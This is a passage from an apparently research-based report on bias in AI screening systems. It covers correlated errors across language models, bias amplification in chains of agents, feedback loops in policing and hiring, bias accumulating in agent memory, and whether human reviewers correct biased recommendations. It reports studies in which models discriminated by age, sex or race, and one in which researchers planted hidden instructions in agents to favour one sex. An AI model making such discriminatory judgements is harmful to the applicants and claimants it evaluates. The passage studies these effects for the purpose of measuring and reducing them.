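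The loss from sharing a ranking can be small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer, and the rankings follow one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. The best candidate gets neither job 11.6% of the time if both firms use their own rankings, and 12.7% of the time if both use the shared one. The average combined value of the two hires falls only from 4.48 to 4.47.

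To measure the effect on the people being judged, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. In the example of the ten employers, the result is 80 / 10.7, or about 7.5. In their experiments, training models on the same data usually raised this ratio. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, systems trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. So two employers that build on the same model won't necessarily reject the same applicants.

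### How similar are different models?

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using more than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

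Two studies found that different language models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

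These figures are for factual questions and forecasts, so they don't show that the models share biases about people. Humans can also fall for a tempting wrong answer, and the two multiple-choice studies don't compare the models with humans.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs for real job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When all the employers used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the employers' decisions had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Using varied models therefore removed most of the repeated rejection, and some of the remaining 20% may have been unsuitable.

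Bone and colleagues come closest to measuring shared bias. They had ten open-weight models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied the race, sex and age of one of them. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had independently rejected half the applicants, about 1% would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 17.3% after it.

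Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly what employers want. But post-training also made the models less likely to choose older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to choose them. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Graduation dates signaled age, and name-based audits leave those dates unchanged.

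Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the worst-treated group's rate to the best-treated group's fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The models were also fairly small, and they were given short invented profiles rather than full CVs.

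### Repeated rejection in a deployed system

In pymetrics data on real applicants, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so independent decisions would give very roughly 3% and 0.02%. They also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still more common than chance would predict.

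Few of these applicants were assessed by an identical model at two employers. More often, different pymetrics models assessed the same game results, which the company reused for up to 330 days. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52, so the repeated rejections depended partly on where people applied.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the field experiment at 108 companies, where repeated rejections occurred at close to the rate expected if each company decided independently. That comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. The field experiment used invented CVs designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and several employers may reject a weak applicant for good reasons without sharing software. The pymetrics data include no measure of ability, so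 they can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from the software. The data also come from game-based tests, and a language model reading CVs may behave differently.

### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing a screener generally doesn't leave more people without jobs, because the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose 10,000 people apply to ten employers, each with 100 vacancies. If the employers use an identical screener, the same 2,000 people get all the interviews. If they screen independently, about 8,900 people get at least one interview. The identical screener raises the share of people who never get an interview from 11% to 80%, but 1,000 people get jobs either way.

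This is a strong objection to treating 80% as a forecast of unemployment. It assumes that employers whose favourite candidates go elsewhere move down their lists until they fill every vacancy. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that searches could fail if firms all pursue the same people. They also accept that a shared algorithm changes who gets the jobs, though they doubt that it generally makes a whole social group more likely to be excluded. If the shared algorithm is biased against older people, as the models in Bone and colleagues' study were, more of those left without work will be older.

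Some applicants do better when all firms use the same model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, people who found work under a shared model got jobs they liked more, on average, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. This average excludes everyone who found no job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random.

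Theoretical work on the wider harms is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare improves greatly when firms take into account that their competitors see the same ranking. An agent that automatically invites whoever ranks highest does not take this into account.

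The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to every high-impact action. A lender can refuse a loan without giving it to someone else, and an agency can flag a valid benefit claim without approving another in its place. If ten lenders use the same model with the same fixed cut-off, all ten will refuse a person whom the model wrongly scores below it, and the mistake may not benefit anyone else.

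## What happens when a biased output feeds the next decision?

When a biased output feeds the next decision, the bias can grow, shrink or persist. An output can feed the next decision when one agent reads another's answer before giving its own, or when a system learns from cases it selected earlier. In experiments, chains of agents usually became more decisive, but the evidence that they became more discriminatory is weaker. Mathematical models show clearly how learning from past selections can lock in a bias or make it worse, though little of the evidence comes from deployed agents.

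### Agents that read each other's answers

When each stage adds its own penalty, the selection-rate ratios multiply. A chain of agents could widen the gap further if later agents treat earlier answers as evidence. For example, one agent might slightly prefer a younger applicant and write down a reason. The next agent may treat that reason as a finding and favor the younger applicant more strongly.

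Li, Gao and Wang tested this in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (April 2026) with 70 scenarios, including a visa application, a kidney transplant and a job offer. Each scenario had three candidates with nearly identical stories but different ages, genders and races. The first agent gave each candidate a probability of being the right choice and explained its reasons. Each later agent in the chain read the scenario and the previous agent's answer, then gave its own probabilities and reasons.

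In one scenario, a website had to decide whether to suspend a user's account. The first agent gave the three users probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second gave 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the third and fourth both gave 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The later agents repeated much of the first one's reasoning almost word for word.

To measure the change, Li, Gao and Wang used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when all candidates get the same probability and 1 when one candidate gets everything. With *k* candidates, sorted from the lowest probability *p*₁ to the highest *p*ₖ, the formula is

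*G* = Σ (2*l* − *k* − 1) *p*ₗ / (*k* − 1), summed over *l* = 1 to *k*

With three candidates, this simplifies to the highest probability minus the lowest. Suppose one agent answers (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the next answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The paper gives both 0.267 and 0.400 for the same example because its worked calculation divides by 3 instead of 2. The amplification is 1.5 either way, because it is the ratio of a later agent's average Gini coefficient to the first agent's.

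The table shows this ratio for the last agent in each layout, calculated from the paper's published averages.

| Layout | Models tested | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical agents in a row | 8 | 1.40 | 0.80–1.65 |
| Four agents with different professions | 8 | 1.28 | 0.89–1.75 |
| Four agents with different tasks | 8 | 1.42 | 1.12–2.03 |
| Parallel branches | 8 | 1.57 | 1.02–1.97 |
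| Fully connected layers | 8 | 1.58 | 1.08–2.17 |
| Branches that merge halfway and at the end | 8 | 1.90 | 1.33–2.33 |
| Four fully connected units in a row | 4 | 2.12 | 1.65–2.56 |

The ratio rose in nearly every case. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose ratio fell when the agents were identical or differed only in profession. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap between the highest and lowest probability grew from 0.20 to 0.28 on average over four identical agents.

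Longer systems amplified bias more, but the growth slowed. When Li, Gao and Wang connected four units in a row, the first unit produced more than half of the total increase in all four models. GPT-4o's average barely changed after the second unit.

Some designs limited the growth of bias. An agent assigned to re-examine earlier answers lowered the Gini coefficient in six of the eight models, but the agent that then wrote the summary raised it again in all eight. In tests on two DeepSeek models, bias grew less when each agent saw only the previous answer instead of the whole history. Mixing two models gave a result between those of the two models alone.

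Outside text can also start the process. Li, Gao and Wang added one sentence to the visa scenario: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." A Gemini model had given applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 without that sentence. When it was included, the first agent gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next three each gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Li, Gao and Wang call this sentence neutral, but it plainly favours the young. Most of the shift also came from the sentence, not the chain. The gap between the youngest and oldest applicants jumped from 0.1 to 0.5 at the first agent and then rose only to 0.6. The result is a reason to be careful about what an agent reads, but the sentence was tested in only one scenario, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

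### Why a more decisive chain may not be more biased

The Gini coefficient measures how strongly an agent prefers one candidate, whoever that is. If a chain grew more confident about a woman in one scenario and about a man in the next, the average Gini coefficient would rise even though neither sex gained overall. A company that always picks the top candidate would also make the same choice whether the agent's output was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

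Li, Gao and Wang checked which groups were favored in one system, a chain of four DeepSeek-V3 agents. They found that the last agent chose younger people, women and Black people more often. But they reported this preference only for that agent, so the result doesn't show whether the chain strengthened it or the first agent already had it.

The prompts also invited discrimination by telling the agents to consider age, race and gender when choosing which person to prioritise. An agent could split its probabilities evenly, but it could not approve or reject all three candidates, as a real visa office could. An even split was not always the fairest answer. In the transplant scenario, the patients were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and age affects how long a patient is likely to benefit from a kidney. One job candidate had "100 years of experience", which an agent might reasonably distrust.

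The eight models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The audits of newer models found mostly small differences between groups, so a chain of newer models may have less bias to pass on.

### Experiments that measured who gained

Wu, Jiang and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) by planting a bias with a known direction. Five models predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, and the researchers gave one or more agents a hidden instruction to favour one sex in borderline cases. They then measured how far the gap in predicted failure rates between the sexes moved in the intended direction, compared with the same system without the instruction.

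The largest system had three agents. One explained patterns in the data, one made a prediction, and a judge settled any disagreement between that prediction and one from an ordinary statistical model. In the mathematics course, an instruction to favour female students moved Gemini 3's gap by 7.7, 10.3 or 0.8 percentage points when only one agent received it, depending on which agent. When all three received it, the gap moved by 36.6 points, nearly twice the 18.8-point sum of the separate shifts.

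Wu and colleagues conclude that biased agents can amplify each other beyond the sum of their separate effects, but their figures show this for only some models. In the same test, GPT-5.4's combined shift was also larger than the sum, but only by 3.3 points (10.3 against 7.0). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+, the combined shift was smaller than the sum.

The study also shows how a system can suppress a bias. When only the predicting agent was told to favour female students, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the average shift by 74%. This worked because the system used the statistical model's probability whenever the two predictions agreed, so the biased agent could affect the result only when they disagreed. The protection weakened when the judge was given the same instruction, so an extra check helps most when it doesn't share the bias it is meant to catch.

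An agent that follows a hidden instruction may behave differently from one with a bias of its own. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested agents without hidden instructions. They built 20 systems, each with three different models that debated a case for up to five rounds. The models predicted either a person's income or a bank customer's credit risk, and the researchers compared the results for men and women.

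The table shows three of the income systems, each of which debated in two formats. The gap is the difference between how often predictions were correct for men and for women.

| Models in the system | Gap for each model alone | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
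| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

Debate usually reduced the differences slightly. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, it grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit risk. The gap in the share of positive predictions that were correct grew about tenfold in the most extreme cases.

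A tenfold increase can still be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.003 to 0.03. The income test also used only 488 people. If a third of them were women, four changed predictions about women could move the accuracy gap by about 0.025, roughly as much as it rose in the first system in the table. Some of the unpredictability that Madigan and colleagues found may therefore be due to chance, but they are right that a company should test the whole system and not just its parts.

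Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (September 2026) studied how a stubborn minority affects a group in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*. They had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four policy questions for ten rounds, answering on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents always answered 2, while the others could change their answers by one step per round. On AI safety regulation, the other agents moved 0.02 points towards agreement with no stubborn agents, 0.25 points with two and 1.49 points with ten.

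On the other three questions, the agents moved by 0.66 to 0.78 points even when none of them was stubborn, so the model already leaned towards agreement. Berjawi and colleagues also found much larger shifts than in a standard mathematical model of opinion change, but that model kept pulling each agent back towards its starting opinion, while the prompts reminded the Llama agents only of their latest one. The experiment concerned policy opinions, so it doesn't show that one biased hiring agent would persuade others to reject the same applicants.

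### When a system finds only what it looks for

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop. Police find more crime where they patrol more, and a system that counts the crimes they find may send patrols back to the same places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of red balls for one district and blue balls for another. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of where crime happens and the chance that the police patrol the red district the next day.

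Suppose the police find a crime on 10% of patrols in either district. Patrols should then be split evenly, but the urn doesn't tend toward an even split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. In one run out of five, one district ends up with at least 90% of the patrols purely because of early luck.

Past bias also persists. If the urn starts with 12 red balls and 8 blue ones because the police used to patrol the red district more, that district's share stays at 60% on average. The new data seem to confirm the old pattern, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

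Now suppose the police find a crime on 11% of patrols in the red district and 10% in the blue one. In proportion to crime, the red district should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. But when it has 52.4% of the balls, its share of new balls is

(0.524 × 0.11) / (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) = 54.8%

The red district's share therefore keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run, nearly all patrols go to the district with slightly more crime. They call this a runaway feedback loop and also demonstrated it in a simulation based on Oakland, California.

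One district can take an extremely long time to dominate. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and grows at its average rate, the red district needs about 22 million patrols to reach a 75% share. With discovery rates of 20% and 10%, it needs only about 600. When districts are nearly equal, early luck and old bias matter far more than the eventual runaway. An agent that handles thousands of cases a day would get through the early stages much faster than a police force.

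Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discount discoveries from places that the police patrol often. When the police find a crime in the red district, they add a ball only with a probability equal to the blue district's share, and vice versa. Suppose the red district has 80% of the balls and both districts have a discovery rate of 10%. Over 100 patrols, the expected numbers are:

| | Red district | Blue district |
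|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 80 | 20 |
| Crimes found | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that a discovery adds a ball | 20% | 80% |
| Balls added | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two districts now gain balls at the same rate, so the split drifts back towards half and half. If the true rates differ, the split moves towards the ratio of those rates.

The correction can't work in a district with no patrols, because there are no discoveries to adjust. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, they will find more crime per patrol there, and the correction will treat that as a real difference in crime. Crimes that residents report can weaken the feedback loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that they don't remove it.

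### People can learn a model's bias

People can also be part of a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied 1,401 participants in a series of experiments. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

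Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. On new arrays, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the pattern, much like the 2017 model that labelled too many cooks as women.

The model exaggerated the bias more when the training answers were noisier. When the researchers changed just enough correct answers to make 53% of all answers "more sad", the model reproduced the 3-point bias without increasing it. When the answers were random except for the same 3-point bias, the model answered "more sad" every time, because the most common answer was its best guess.

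Next, a new group of people worked with the biased model. On their own, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 arrays, they then gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. When the model disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the model's also rose, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

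This drift didn't occur when people saw answers from other people instead of the model, partly because the human answers were less biased (about 55% were "more sad"). People also drifted less when they thought the model's answers came from a human. When people worked with an accurate model, their judgements improved.

The experiment shows that people can absorb a model's bias, not just accept its biased answers case by case. But judging a face in half a second is very different from reading a CV, and the participants had no professional experience to rely on. Glickman and Sharot also didn't train a new model on the second group's answers here, so they showed each step of a possible loop but didn't run it repeatedly.

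### A hiring agent that learns from its own selections

Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring has the same problem as policing, because an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them. Suppose the hiring agent from the first section again invites 580 men and 420 women and, for simplicity, that the company hires them all. If half of each group does the job well, the company now has 290 successful men and 210 successful women.

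If the company retrains the agent on the successful employees alone, 58% of its good examples are men. The agent may learn that men are a better bet, although men and women succeeded equally often. Success rates would give a fairer picture than counts:

290 / 580 = 50%

210 / 420 = 50%

The danger is greater if the company retrains the agent using its past invitations as the correct answers. An agent that copied them perfectly would keep giving men 58% of the invitations. If each retraining raised the odds of an invitation going to a man by 10%, the men's share would reach 69% after five rounds and 78% after ten. The 10% is an assumption, but the photo and face experiments suggest that exaggeration is most likely when the applications say little about who should get an invitation.

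Feedback can also correct a bias. If the agent sets a higher bar for women, the women who get through should perform better than the men on average. A company that compares their results fairly could notice this and lower the bar. But if the agent rejects everyone with a certain gap in their CV, the company will never learn from its results that some of them would have done well.

One remedy is to invite a few applicants at random from below the cut-off and record the chance each one had. When the company retrains the agent, it can then count someone who had a 10% chance of an invitation ten times as heavily as someone who was certain to get one, following the same logic as the policing correction. The company has to interview some weaker candidates, and the remedy still depends on managers rating employees fairly.

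Human decisions may not provide clean training data either. Recruiters who see the agent's scores every day could gradually adopt its bias, as participants did in the face experiment. If the company then retrains the agent on the recruiters' choices, the training data may contain the agent's own bias, even when recruiters decide some cases without seeing a recommendation.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that such a loop already makes each generation of models more biased than the last. The audits of hiring decisions don't show this steady trend, and none of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested reliably favoured white names. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues are partly concerned with hidden biases, such as reactions to dialect, which name-based audits don't test.

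In one experiment, language models developed preferences between invented groups while selecting candidates. The models had no history of these groups to learn from, and the researchers controlled the candidates' quality. This suggests that an agent may be able to form a new bias while it works, without retraining.

### What an agent remembers

Many agents store notes from earlier interactions and retrieve them later, so an old output can affect a new decision even if the model never changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls one result "memory bias". An agent might infer once that a person is "likely low income" and then use that guess in every later interaction. The person may have no way to correct the guess, because it does not appear in any official record.

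*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers tested six models with three kinds of memory system, simulating 100 exchanges with a user. In some tests, up to 30% of the user's messages combined an ordinary question with a prejudiced remark, such as a complaint that a group is unreliable. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the agent to score, from 0 to 100, people who differed only in a group characteristic.

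The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points over 80 exchanges, depending on the memory system. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between their averages, so the largest increase would mean that the gap widened by about 11 points. Bias in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed nearly flat even when the models received many prejudiced remarks.

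Bias about one characteristic sometimes spread to others. When Ma and colleagues used remarks about only one characteristic, such as income, bias on other characteristics increased in 70% of the comparisons. Chance alone would produce increases in about half, so the bias did spread, though far from always. Remarks about age often reduced other biases, perhaps because they made the agent focus on speed and efficiency.

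A general instruction to stay neutral helped only a little. Having a separate model check the retrieved memories and label any that seemed biased worked better. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, this cut the increase in DeepSeek-V3.1's bias by 43% to 55%. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, was an unreliable checker. It was tested on two models with three memory systems each, and in three of those six cases bias grew more than with no check.

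In this experiment, the prejudice came from the user, not from the agent's own decisions. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tests something closer to a loop between agents. One agent completes tasks, a biased evaluator scores its work, and another agent retrieves those experiences from a shared memory to solve new tasks. The paper reports that bias can spread this way, depending on its type. But it tested preferences for long answers and for appeals to authority, so it is unclear whether a preference for one group of applicants would spread in the same way.

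## Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Human reviewers correct some biased recommendations but accept many others. In field studies, they narrowed the gaps between groups when they had information the AI lacked or could look for candidates it hadn't suggested. They did worst in an experiment where equally good candidates differed in almost nothing but the AI's recommendation. Reviewers who ignore an AI's advice can still make biased decisions because they have their own biases.

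The usual worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one experiment the report cites, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

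### When nothing else separates the candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how closely people follow an AI that prefers one race. They had 528 people in the US shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each scenario showed five CVs. Two were from white men and two were from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). A separate panel had rated these four candidates as about equally qualified. The fifth candidate had experience for a different job.

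Participants had four minutes to choose three people. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two people from one group and one from the other, so every such shortlist favoured one group. Wilson and colleagues counted how often these shortlists favoured the white candidates across 1,526 scenarios.

They simulated the AI, which let them set its bias. Under severe bias, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, they copied the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs. They also tested those preferences in reverse.

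| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did, high-status jobs | How often people did, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
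| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without an AI, or with a balanced one, people showed no reliable preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ reliably from its recommendation rates. When it was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% to 86% of the time for low-status ones. The results for moderate bias are a little less firm than they appear in the table, because three of the eight comparisons with choices made without an AI or with a balanced one were not statistically significant.

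The 90% is the share of scenarios in which people sided with the AI, and even a lopsided shortlist included one person from the other group. At that rate, 95% of the favoured group and 55% of the other group would be shortlisted over many scenarios, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. If people sided with the AI in 75% of scenarios, the ratio would be 0.71.

Participants had little chance of spotting the bias. Each saw one scenario with moderate bias and one with severe bias. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four equal candidates at random would pick both from the same group a third of the time, so one such pair doesn't show that the AI is biased. Following the AI also didn't mean choosing worse candidates, since all four were equally good. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers don't correct a bias when they have no other basis for choosing, but weaker evidence about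 a recruiter who can see that the AI has passed over a clearly better candidate.

The participants were also online volunteers, not typical recruiters, and earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. In 15% of the original scenarios they picked the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded those answers. Hiring experience did not seem to change how people responded to the AI, but the researchers tested this only in an exploratory analysis.

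Being sceptical of the AI gave only partial protection. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. These people's choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched a stereotype, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, but by 49 points when it ran against the stereotype. This result is also exploratory, but it matters because newer models more often favour women and Black applicants, and a reviewer watching for the traditional bias may miss that.

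Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how readily people link, for example, a racial group with high status. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates selected those who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. That figure is too uncertain to justify a training programme. The order of the tasks mattered only in combination with the status of the job, and none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The estimate also covers all the scenarios, including those without a biased AI, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist one.

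### Reviewers who ignore the AI can still be biased

Professionals behaved very differently in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at the addition task or repaid more.

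A third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest saw grades from one of two AIs. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even so, the professionals followed both AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair.

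Official summaries give different impressions of how often reviewers followed the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), from the team that ran the study, reported that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". The lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the second could easily think the professionals did what the AI recommended.

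The professionals barely followed the AI. Even when its overall grades for two applicants were as far apart as they could be, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, and explicitly contrasts it with automation bias.

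Ignoring the AI did not lead to better choices. Bankers with the generic AI picked applicants who repaid an average of 109.8 units on a loan of 100. Following its recommendations would have returned 119.8. Recruiters picked people who completed an average of 59.9 sums, compared with 64.8 for the AI's choices. Without an AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The AI's lead may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test it on, but the professionals clearly weren't overruling it because they knew better.

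The weak influence still changed who got chosen. On their own, the professionals favoured women and Germans. According to the conference paper, the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The 2025 report's main analysis instead describes a smaller preference for women with either AI, though the report also describes a switch to favouring men among the male professionals. In both versions, the generic AI pushed choices towards men, but they differ on whether the professionals then favoured men overall.

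The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI disregarded nationality, but German professionals who used it were still biased against Italians. So even if an AI ignores nationality, the decision can still depend on it when the reviewer can see it and has a preference. But people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so the AIs did not seem to give anyone an excuse to discriminate more.

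An employer can't learn much from asking reviewers how they use an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relationship between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Before the experiment, 51% had said they preferred male applicants, yet those who decided alone favoured women.

### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

The most encouraging hiring data come from Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works at Jobindex, the Danish job portal they studied. From April 2023 to July 2025, they followed 58,765 jobs where an AI suggested 100 candidates for each. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 of these jobs and then usually searched the database themselves. For the other 21,695, they only searched the database.

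The table shows women's selection-rate ratio at each point. The ratio for the AI alone is what it would have been if Jobindex had contacted the top names on the list, in the same number as the recruiter contacted for each job.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
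| The same recruiters, in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |
| Combined process (list and searches) | 0.854 |

The combined process came closest to equal rates, 0.041 closer than recruiters who worked without the AI. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which does not match its table.) But most of the gain came from the searches. When recruiters chose from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.791, slightly worse than when they ignored it. This figure is the best guide to a process in which a person can only accept or reject an agent's suggestions. The ratios also imply that only about a quarter of the people contacted in the combined process came from the AI's list.

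Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often depending on the industry and how hard the job looked to fill, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. The AI's own lists suggest that they did. Their ratio was 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters consulted the AI and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters selected any candidates, so most of the combined process's 0.041 lead could come from the kind of job rather than from any benefit of working with the AI.

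The recruiters' improvement on the AI's list is harder to explain away because it concerns the same jobs. It is also puzzling because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results. Women whom recruiters saw on the list were about 22% more likely to be contacted than men they saw there (0.791 / 0.650, the ratio for contacted candidates divided by the ratio for those seen). In searches by recruiters who skipped the AI, the women they saw were about 18% more likely to be contacted than the men.

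One explanation is that the AI and the search engine both held women to a higher standard, so the women who appeared were better candidates on average. Recruiters who judged everyone by the same standard would then contact more of them and undo part of the bias without knowing anyone's sex. Kaya and Bogers suggest instead that recruiters may have been aiming for a varied shortlist, perhaps unconsciously. They could have inferred gender from details in the CVs. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and because Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, they can't show whether the women contacted were stronger candidates.

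Part of each gap may reflect which jobs employers advertised, because the comparison is with everyone in the CV database, whatever their qualifications. Rates were more equal at the stages where recruiters paid closer attention. For recruiters working alone, the ratio was 0.687 among the CVs they saw in search results, 0.693 among those they opened and 0.813 among the people they contacted. More equal lists also drew positive replies from candidates very slightly more often.

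### Reviewers who know something the tool does not

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from child protection. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since 2016, a tool has given the worker a risk score, which the worker can overrule for most reports.

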